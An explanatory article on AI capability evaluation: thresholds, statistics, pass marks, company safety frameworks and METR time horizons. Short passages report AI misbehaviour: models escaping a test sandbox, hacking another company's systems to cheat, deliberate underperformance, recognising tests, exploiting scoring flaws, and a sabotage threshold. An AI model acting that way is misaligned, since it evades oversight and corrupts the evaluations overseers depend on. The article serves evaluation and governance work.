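# How to decide whether an AI system has reached a target capability level: behavioural and cognitive tests

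## What a capability test has to decide

A capability test checks whether an AI system can do a stated kind of task, such as writing working software or guiding a beginner through a laboratory method. For most of the field's history, researchers used these tests to compare systems. People now also base decisions on whether a system has reached a particular level of ability.

AI companies are the clearest case. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how a company will manage risk as its models get stronger. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a decision when a system reaches them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice, gives a typical threshold: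 the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company whose model has that ability must add safeguards or, under some frameworks, assess the remaining risk again before release.

The European Commission takes a similar approach in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code sort risks into tiers and describe in advance the protections they will need once a model reaches each tier. Business partners can also write contracts that require a payment or transfer of rights when a system reaches a given level of ability. Scientists rely on the same kind of judgement when they report that models can now do something.

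From here on, I'll use a less alarming example than weapons-making, the claim that "this system can do the work of a junior software engineer." An employer might freeze hiring because of this claim, and an AI company might tighten its security.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Suppose an evaluator gives the system 200 bug reports from real software projects and it fixes 120, or 60%. That score is its performance on this particular test. Its capability is what it can do under suitable conditions when someone gives it the task. The evaluator can't observe capability directly and has to infer it from the score. The estimate can be too low if the system had poor tools, or too high if it had seen some of the answers before.

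It helps to state a theory of what being capable at a task means, because anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed one, as Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2025). Researchers often skip this step. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that they report results on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as if these results were the same thing as capabilities.

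A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model that separates propensities from capabilities. In this model, more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. In one of the paper's examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because its average payoff is $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, and both can make these mistakes even if they are good at arithmetic. Across six families of language models, the researchers predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. Similarly, a system with all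 the skills of a junior engineer could fail at the job because it tends to declare work finished too early.

A model's capabilities are a poor guide to how it will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which puts models under pressure to use harmful tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code therefore requires companies to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

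Sometimes a model's propensity spoils its capability score. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run is nearly worthless as a measure of how well the models can do the set exercises, but the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than most exercises could provide.

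### Why a failed test is ambiguous

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability only if it succeeds reliably over a range of tasks. A single task isn't enough to show that a model has or lacks an ability, because the result could be luck. A program that picks words at random could, very occasionally, produce a perfect bug fix.

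A model can fail a test even if it has the capability, because results also depend on what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, how the evaluator samples the model's answers, and the software around the model. Similarly, a human engineer who can program will fail to fix a bug if she has no access to the code. A model can also succeed reliably without having the capability, for example if it has memorised the answers.

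Their definition deals with all of this in one conditional. A model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions under which, if its output is best explained as directed at the task, the output reliably succeeds. More loosely, the model would reliably succeed if it tried. "Tried" here does not imply that the model has a mind. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural check for trying, in which the evaluator alters the input and watches the output. If the task is bug fixing, changing the bug should change the fix, while rewording the report without changing the bug should leave the fix the same. If both happen, bug fixing is a good explanation of what the model is doing.

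The evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the check, computes the success rate on the rest, repeats the exercise under several sets of conditions, and credits the model with the best result. This can change the verdict a great deal. Suppose a system makes a real attempt at 40 out of 100 bug reports and fixes 36. An employer gets 36 fixes from 100 reports, but on Harding and Sharadin's account the relevant figure is 36 out of 40, or 90%. They also caution that the narrower the range of tasks on which a model tries, the less anyone should conclude from the result. If the 40 reports were the easy ones, the 90% figure would overstate how well the system fixes bugs in general.

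A harder problem arises with a model trained never to attempt some harmful task, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to call it able to do the task. Harding and Sharadin admit the difficulty and suggest requiring that the model have some practically available action that would bring about the result if attempted. The case is mostly hypothetical for present-day models because, as they note, clever prompts get round this kind of training and a little further training easily undoes it. An evaluator worried about misuse therefore has good reason to count the capability as present.

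The test also has to define "reliably" with a number, and a single pass rate can conceal differences in which tasks a system can do and how consistently it does them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates losing an ability from losing reliability by giving a model several attempts at each task. Suppose two systems each get four attempts at ten tasks. The first solves six tasks every time and the other four never. The second solves six tasks on three attempts out of four, three tasks on two out of four, and the last one never. Both pass 24 of 40 attempts, or 60%, but the first can do only six of the tasks, while the second can do nine, none of them dependably. Which one is closer to a junior engineer depends on whether somebody will check the work. For some harmful abilities, a single success in many attempts may be enough to worry about.

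A model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three: random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording in the question, and a scoring program that misreads the answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to check whether a low score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance. Poor elicitation, meaning a weak choice of prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training, also lowers scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats good elicitation as a condition for making confident claims about thresholds.

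Some arithmetic shows how uneven the damage is. One theory of capability that Jo and Wilson review has two error rates. A "slip" is a wrong answer from a test-taker who has the skill, and a "guess" is a right answer from one who lacks it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has the skill, and a system without the skill would answer correctly 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

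| Chance of a slip | Probability of the skill after one success | Probability of the skill after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (good test conditions) | 82% | 11% |
| 50% (poor test conditions) | 71% | 38% |

Poor test conditions slightly weaken the evidence from a success and remove most of the evidence from a failure. Running more tasks under the same conditions does not help much, because the failures share a cause. Jo and Wilson stress that the errors of AI systems often depend systematically on phrasing, settings and context, so they do not average out as random human slips would.

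### Behavioural and cognitive tests

An evaluator can test the claim about the junior engineer in two broad ways. A behavioural test gives the system the work itself, or something like it, and checks whether the system does the task. For example, the system might be given real bug reports, with the software's maintainers deciding whether to accept each fix. A cognitive test tries to measure the abilities the work depends on, such as keeping to a plan over a long job or learning the layout of unfamiliar code. Both kinds normally use only the system's outputs, but the evaluator draws different conclusions from them.

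Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a score on one set of tasks often does little to explain why a system succeeded or to predict how it will do on new tasks. Cognitive testing is attractive because an evaluator who knows the system's level on each underlying ability, and how much of each ability a new task demands, can in principle predict the result without running the task. This requires a longer chain of inference, because someone must first have identified the right abilities, measured them properly, and worked out what the task demands.

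If the decision concerns a job that the evaluator can set as a test, performance on that job is usually stronger evidence than a cognitive test. Cognitive tests are more useful when the real task is too dangerous or too slow to run, or when the claim is about ability in general. As Harding and Sharadin concede, behaviour alone cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in every condition, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell them apart. An employer can ignore this problem, but a scientist who claims that a model understands code has to address it.

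### Proxies and construct validity

Even behavioural tests rarely include the real work that people care about. A junior engineer's work lasts months and includes vague requests, meetings and other people's mistakes. Bug reports with automatic scoring are a proxy for that work, a stand-in that is easier to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

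A proxy can err by passing outputs that don't meet the real goal or by failing outputs that do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if it never makes the first error and complete if it never makes the second. An automatic check on bug fixes is unsound if it accepts a fix that breaks some other part of the program, and incomplete if it rejects good fixes for a trivial reason. Harding and Sharadin describe an example of incompleteness in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between versions because the scoring could not handle a change in how the model formatted its code.

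Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers had to justify measures of things nobody can see, such as personality. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes competing accounts of it. In the account reflected in the title, an ability belongs to a web of relations to other abilities, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with other measures as the web predicts. In another account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions behind a particular interpretation and use of the score. The second account suits threshold decisions well because a test can be good enough for one use and useless for another. For example, bug reports may be adequate for ranking two coding systems but useless for deciding whether to stop hiring.

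A valid test of the junior engineer should cover the whole job, including reviewing code and asking for missing information, in a setting that resembles the place where the system will work. Its scores should predict later results on the job and should not depend on unrelated skills. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a special format, which can be difficult in itself. They also warn against reusing questions from existing tests. For example, examiners who forbid calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that make the sums easy, so a model's score on that exam does not predict how it handles less convenient numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

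### Ruling in and ruling out

A test rules a capability in if it shows that the system has reached the level, and rules it out if it shows that the system has not. Many tests do neither, and an undecided result can still have consequences. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models could give such help.

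Chance is one reason for an undecided result. The system that fixed 120 of 200 bug reports might have fixed 112 or 127 of a different 200. A confidence interval expresses this. It is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 120 out of 200 the usual formula gives

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 60% ± 6.8 points,

or roughly 53% to 67%. The 95% describes the method: if evaluators drew fresh sets of 200 reports over and over and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true success rate on reports of that kind. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of being right.

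The evaluator then compares the interval with a pass mark. If the mark is 50%, the whole interval lies above it, and the system passes this test, allowing for chance. If the mark is 70%, the whole interval lies below it, and the system falls short. If the mark is 65%, it lies inside the interval, and the result is inconclusive. Fewer tasks make an inconclusive result more likely because they widen the interval. A system that fixes 30 out of 50 also scores 60%, but its interval runs from 46% to 74%. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error. Bad prompts, leaked answers or an invalid test can put the true capability far outside it.

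Evaluators can raise a false alarm by concluding that the system has reached the level when it has not, or miss a crossing by concluding that it has not when it has. For a given test, moving the pass mark to reduce one error increases the other, so the right balance depends on what each would cost. Suppose a false alarm wastes $1 million on unneeded security and a missed crossing leads to $20 million of damage. Acting then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the system has reached the level exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. For the employer with the hiring freeze, a false alarm may be the more expensive error. Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension in public policy, where governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

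Ruling out a capability is usually harder than confirming it because, under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed under *some* suitable conditions. One good set-up can therefore show that the capability is present, but showing that it is absent means ruling out success in every set-up, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input. Even after 0 successes in 50 tasks, a 95% interval for the success rate reaches about 7%. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes poor results even harder to interpret.

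Evaluators get round this by ruling out something easier. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is weaker in every respect, they can usually stop there. Otherwise, they look for a bottleneck, a skill the harmful outcome requires, and test for that skill alone. This method is only as reliable as the experts' judgement that the bottleneck can't be avoided. The most resource-intensive option is to simulate a large part of the whole scenario, with and without the model's help.

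By the same logic, a whole job is an exception to the rule. If a system cannot make sense of an unfamiliar code base under any conditions a competent evaluator can devise, it cannot do a junior engineer's job, and one well-run test of that skill may be enough to show this. Showing that the system can do the job would take evidence on every part that matters.

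## Writing down the target level and the pass mark

The claim that "this system can do the work of a junior software engineer" is too vague to test. Two evaluators could run careful tests and reach opposite conclusions because one took "the work" to mean fixing bugs and the other the whole job. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for thresholds that are clear, grounded in evidence and usable in practice, with numbers so that people can tell when a system is getting close. For most targets, this means specifying the domain, the comparison group, the tools and time allowed, the required reliability, the evidence that would count, and the consequence of passing.

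### From a label to a testable statement

The employer who is considering a hiring freeze could define the domain as the tasks that the company's first-year engineers completed over the past year. If the company's log shows 50% bug fixes, 30% small new features and 20% reviews of colleagues' code, the employer would draw 200 tasks in those proportions. The log doesn't include meetings, so the employer should state that the claim covers only logged tasks, not all of the engineers' work.

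"Junior" could mean a new graduate or someone with three years' experience. The employer picks engineers in their first year at the company because those are the people it would stop hiring. Students recruited online would be cheaper to test, but they are a different group.

The tools and time allowed can change the result as much as the choice of people. A first-year engineer can run the code, search the documentation and ask a colleague for help. The employer gives the system the same access, lets it ask a team lead up to three questions, and allows two working days and $100 of computing per task. Without a spending limit, a system could pass the test while costing ten times an engineer's salary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the AI company Anthropic, includes a similar limit. Under one of its thresholds, AI must be able to replace the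 company's research staff at costs "within a factor of 5".

For reliability, the employer allows one attempt per task and requires success on more than 63% of tasks. Justifying that threshold is a separate problem. A task counts as a success if the software's maintainers accept the work without knowing who or what produced it, and nobody reports a resulting fault within 30 days. The tasks must be newer than the system's training data, so the system can't have memorised the solutions.

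The consequence needs the same care, including what happens if the result is unclear. The finished statement might read:

> The system succeeds at the first attempt on more than 63% of tasks, the rate expected of a barely acceptable first-year engineer. The tasks are drawn in proportion from the past year's log, and the system has the same access, time and budget as a first-year engineer. If the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 63%, the company stops hiring first-year engineers for six months. Otherwise it keeps hiring and repeats the test in three months.

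With 200 tasks, the system would have to complete 139, or about 70%, for the whole interval to be above 63%. The new claim sounds much less grand than the original, but someone who disagrees with it can now say which part is wrong, for example that 30 days is too short for faults to appear.

### Kinds of target

The employer's target compares the system with a worker who is only just acceptable. A target can also rank the system among people. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does this in its proposed scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work. An "emerging" system is about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th,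 and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Most adults can't program, so a system that writes one simple working program beats most adults but may still be worse than nearly every professional programmer. Morris and colleagues therefore compare systems only with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill. Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all first-year engineers complete between 60% and 66% of the tasks, a few percentage points separate a low percentile from a high one.

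A general level also needs a rule for combining results across tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best language models competent at some tasks, such as short essays, but rated them "emerging" overall because they were not yet competent at enough others. The paper does not specify how many would be enough. Other researchers define AGI by scores on a battery of cognitive tests.

Safety frameworks more often use uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and then use them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, in the version that Jackson and colleagues reviewed in January 2026, is "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks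 for additional expected harm at severe scale". Neither threshold gives a number for "significantly" or "sufficient". Amazon's threshold is more specific, giving both the attacker's skill (an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking) and the basis for comparison (other publicly available research and tools).

With that comparison, an uplift threshold can miss a large cumulative uplift. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the best public tools do, then becomes a public tool itself. After eight models, the attacker is more than twice as effective (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), though no single model added more than 10%. Comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed date avoids this. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

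The same threshold now sets a target based on replacing a defined worker. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) referred to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Since May, AI has had to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the barrier. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the experts it would otherwise have to recruit, of whom perhaps a few hundred exist. The revision raised the required ability but lowered the required harm from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it.

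A target of replacing a human worker is easy to understand but hard to test, because it covers everything the worker does. It can also come too late as a trigger. A system that does 95% of a researcher's work has not replaced the researcher, though it may already have transformed the laboratory. A target based on the rate of progress addresses this by measuring whether the field is moving much faster than it used to. But nobody can determine that by testing one model before release. The evaluator needs a record of past progress, a combined measure of ability, and an estimate of how much of any speed-up AI caused.

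OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model must be able to do. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One convincing demonstration can show that a system has such a capability. But people still have to decide what "reasonably hardened" and "many" mean, and the looser the wording, the more it matters who decides. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has dismantled the team that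 made such assessments.

### How Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. It set the threshold out of concern that AI might speed up the development of better AI so much that nobody has time to evaluate the results.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No separate research threshold, but one for a model that can replicate and adapt on its own |
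| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" (growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but explicitly about progress in overall AI capabilities |
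| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

Anthropic explained that it made the April change because readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling research output need not double progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. A footnote to version 3.4 gives an example of doubled progress. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

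In July Anthropic considered a subtler case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools restore it to that pace. The tools have doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been without them, but the trend is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate. To cross it, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The new rate must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

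One reading of this history, Anthropic's own, is that the company has been learning. It calls the policy a living document, and the April and July revisions do make the threshold clearer. An evaluator could apply the July wording much more easily than "significantly advance AI development".

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a far more demanding one, and a sceptic would question the timing. Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching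 the next level. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

In version 3.0, Anthropic still addresses the main worry about an AI that could do entry-level research, which was that it might sabotage the company's work from within. There is now a separate threshold for sabotage, which requires only "moderate capacity" for acting alone and for subterfuge, in a system with access to sensitive assets. Even so, a company that replaces a threshold just as it becomes hard to rule out invites suspicion, whatever its motives. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by judging its next few models against both the old and new wording and publishing both verdicts.

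### A contract and a bill

For years Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which humans or how to count the work. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial threshold instead. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

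Accountants could apply that definition much more easily than the charter's, but its construct validity is poor. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a general system and earn little because competitors sold something similar for less.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would run to 2032 in any case. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel was a sensible check on that. But the panel would still have needed a standard for judging AGI, and the announcement did not include one.

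The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. A fixed date doesn't measure intelligence, but the two companies are unlikely to disagree about whether that date has passed.

Legislators face the same difficulty, with higher penalties. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill is unlikely to pass. In that article, superintelligence means a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the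 destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar write "match or exceed" in their own summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The difference is large, because a system exactly as good as people across a broad range of tasks would meet the sponsors' definition but not the one Cappelletti reports. Their summary also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level, so a developer could not escape the ban by releasing a model with its strongest abilities switched off.

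The bill also bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, describes these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another involves getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: a system's capacity to provide uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

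These traits leave out most of what the employer had to write down to describe a level, such as how often a system must deceive people and under what instructions. A chatbot that bluffs well at poker arguably qualifies. Reason argues that the ban would cover AI already in use, because the sponsors said in a press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. A supporter could answer that this is the purpose, because a ban that waits for superintelligence might come too late to enforce. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but early signs are usually a reason for lighter measures, such as closer inspection, and this bill prohibits them along with superintelligence.

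### Setting the pass mark

The employer still has to justify the figure of 63%. Examiners in medicine and other licensed professions have the same problem, since how strict a pass mark of 60% is depends on how hard the exam is. Many of them use a method that the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the job well first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, who is only just good enough. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. The average of all the estimates is the pass mark.

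Suppose three senior engineers judge five tasks. A real test would have many more of both.

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong setting | 90% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Fix a bug that is easy to reproduce | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Add a small feature | 55% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Find the fault in a colleague's code | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Trace a bug that appears only occasionally | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
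| **Average** | **54%** | **63%** | **72%** | **63%** |

A borderline engineer would be expected to complete 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 3.15 of the five tasks, or 63%. If the employer replaced the wrong setting with something harder, the estimates would fall, and so would the pass mark.

The judges disagree enough that the choice of pass mark can change the outcome. Suppose the system again scores 60%, with the same interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The result is inconclusive against the average mark of 63% or Judge A's 54%, but the system clearly falls short of Judge C's 72%. Panels usually discuss and revise their estimates, often after seeing how real candidates did. Adding judges makes the average steadier but does not correct an error they all share.

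Such errors are common. Impara and Plake tested the method's central assumption in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998) by asking science teachers to predict their own pupils' results on a test. Their predictions were not very accurate for the class as a whole and were worse for the borderline pupils. The employer can check the engineers' estimates by giving the same tasks to actual first-year engineers.

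A total score can mislead about an AI system in a way that Angoff had no reason to consider. People who can trace a bug that appears only occasionally can almost always correct a wrong setting, so a total score describes them fairly well. But an AI system could reach 63% by excelling at the hardest tasks while failing easy ones that any first-year engineer would manage, and the employer would then have to assign somebody to supervise the simplest work. Setting a minimum score for each type of task, in addition to the overall pass mark, guards against this.

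### Early-warning marks

If the pass mark is set at the capability level that matters, a pass can come too late. New security measures may take months to build, and the system may have reached that level some time before the latest test. An early-warning threshold is a lower pass mark that leaves time to prepare.

Anthropic's first policy measured this margin in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company tested models after each fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. A model just outside the buffer at one test would need six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous level. By the next test its effective compute would have grown fourfold, leaving a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to spare.

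The scheme depended on knowing what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and Anthropic didn't know. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions. It replaced the fixed figure with informal forecasts, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right margin confidently. In the same revision, it changed the threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which is in effect an early-warning threshold. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer bring in stronger safeguards automatically.

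A company with a record of past scores can work out an early mark, below the real threshold, from how fast scores rise and how long it needs to respond. Suppose the real threshold is 63%, scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the company tests every two months, and its safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, the system passes the early mark just after a test, so the company finds out two months later and then needs four more months to build the safeguards. Over those six months, the score rises by 6 × 3 = 18 points. If the test might also understate the system's ability by 5 points, the early mark should be 63 − 18 − 5 = 40%.

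This calculation is only as accurate as the assumed growth rate. At 5 points a month, the mark would have to be 63 − 30 − 5 = 28%. Past growth is least reliable as a guide for a threshold designed to catch accelerating AI progress, so a company should test more often there as well as lowering the mark. But if the mark is very low, models that never become dangerous will trigger it.

### When to act

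After the test, the company has a probability that the system has crossed the threshold and must decide whether that is high enough to act on. Call the probability *p*. If the company acts, it makes a mistake only when the system has not crossed, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. If it waits, it makes a mistake only when the system has crossed, and the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

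*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm.

Adding *p* × C_false alarm to both sides gives *p* × (C_false alarm + C_miss) > C_false alarm, and therefore

*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even if the danger is probably not there.

Both costs are relative to the cost of the correct decision. Suppose security costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage. A false alarm wastes the $1 million. A miss causes $10 million of damage but saves the $1 million on security, so its net cost is $9 million. That gives the same 10%.

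A rule this cautious requires strong evidence from a test. In the earlier example with a 50% starting probability, one failure under good test conditions left an 11% chance that the system had the skill, which is still high enough to act on. A second failure would lower the chance to about 1.5%, but only if the two failures did not share a cause.

Companies can also take partial measures. If extra monitoring costs $100,000 and would prevent half of the $10 million damage, it is worth having once *p* exceeds 2%, because *p* × $5 million is then more than $100,000. This is a good reason to attach cheap measures to early-warning marks and keep expensive ones for the real threshold.

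Few policies give the probability of having reached a threshold at which a model should be treated as having reached it, but their wording often implies one. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of stronger protection. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses the AI research threshold if Anthropic determines that it does, which puts more of the burden of proof on showing that the danger is present. This difference alone could lead two companies with the same threshold and the same test results to opposite decisions.

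The hardest number to agree on is the harm from a miss. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a pandemic, and most of it would fall on people outside the company making the decision. If the company in the 9-to-1 example counts only the tenth of the harm that it would bear itself, its ratio falls to 0.9 to 1. Under the rule, it should then wait until the probability reaches 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, even though the right threshold for everyone else is still 10%.

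## Tests scored against human working time, and combined capability scores

The pass mark of 63% applies only to one employer's tasks. To compare systems across companies and years, researchers need a common scale of difficulty. They can measure how long skilled people take on each task, or they can infer a test's difficulty from how well many AI systems do on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

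Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. When the system succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

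METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score it. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

METR then gives the AI system suitable software tools, adjusts them on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the system six times on every task in a separate test set. Systems sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs and correct the scores.

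Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the chance that the system succeeds is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of *b*. METR's software picks the *h* and *b* that make the system's actual successes and failures most likely.

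Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 1/(1 + *t*/4) = 0.8, which is 1 hour. On a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days, the system succeeds 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the time. It would reach the employer's 63% mark on tasks of about 2 hours 20 minutes.

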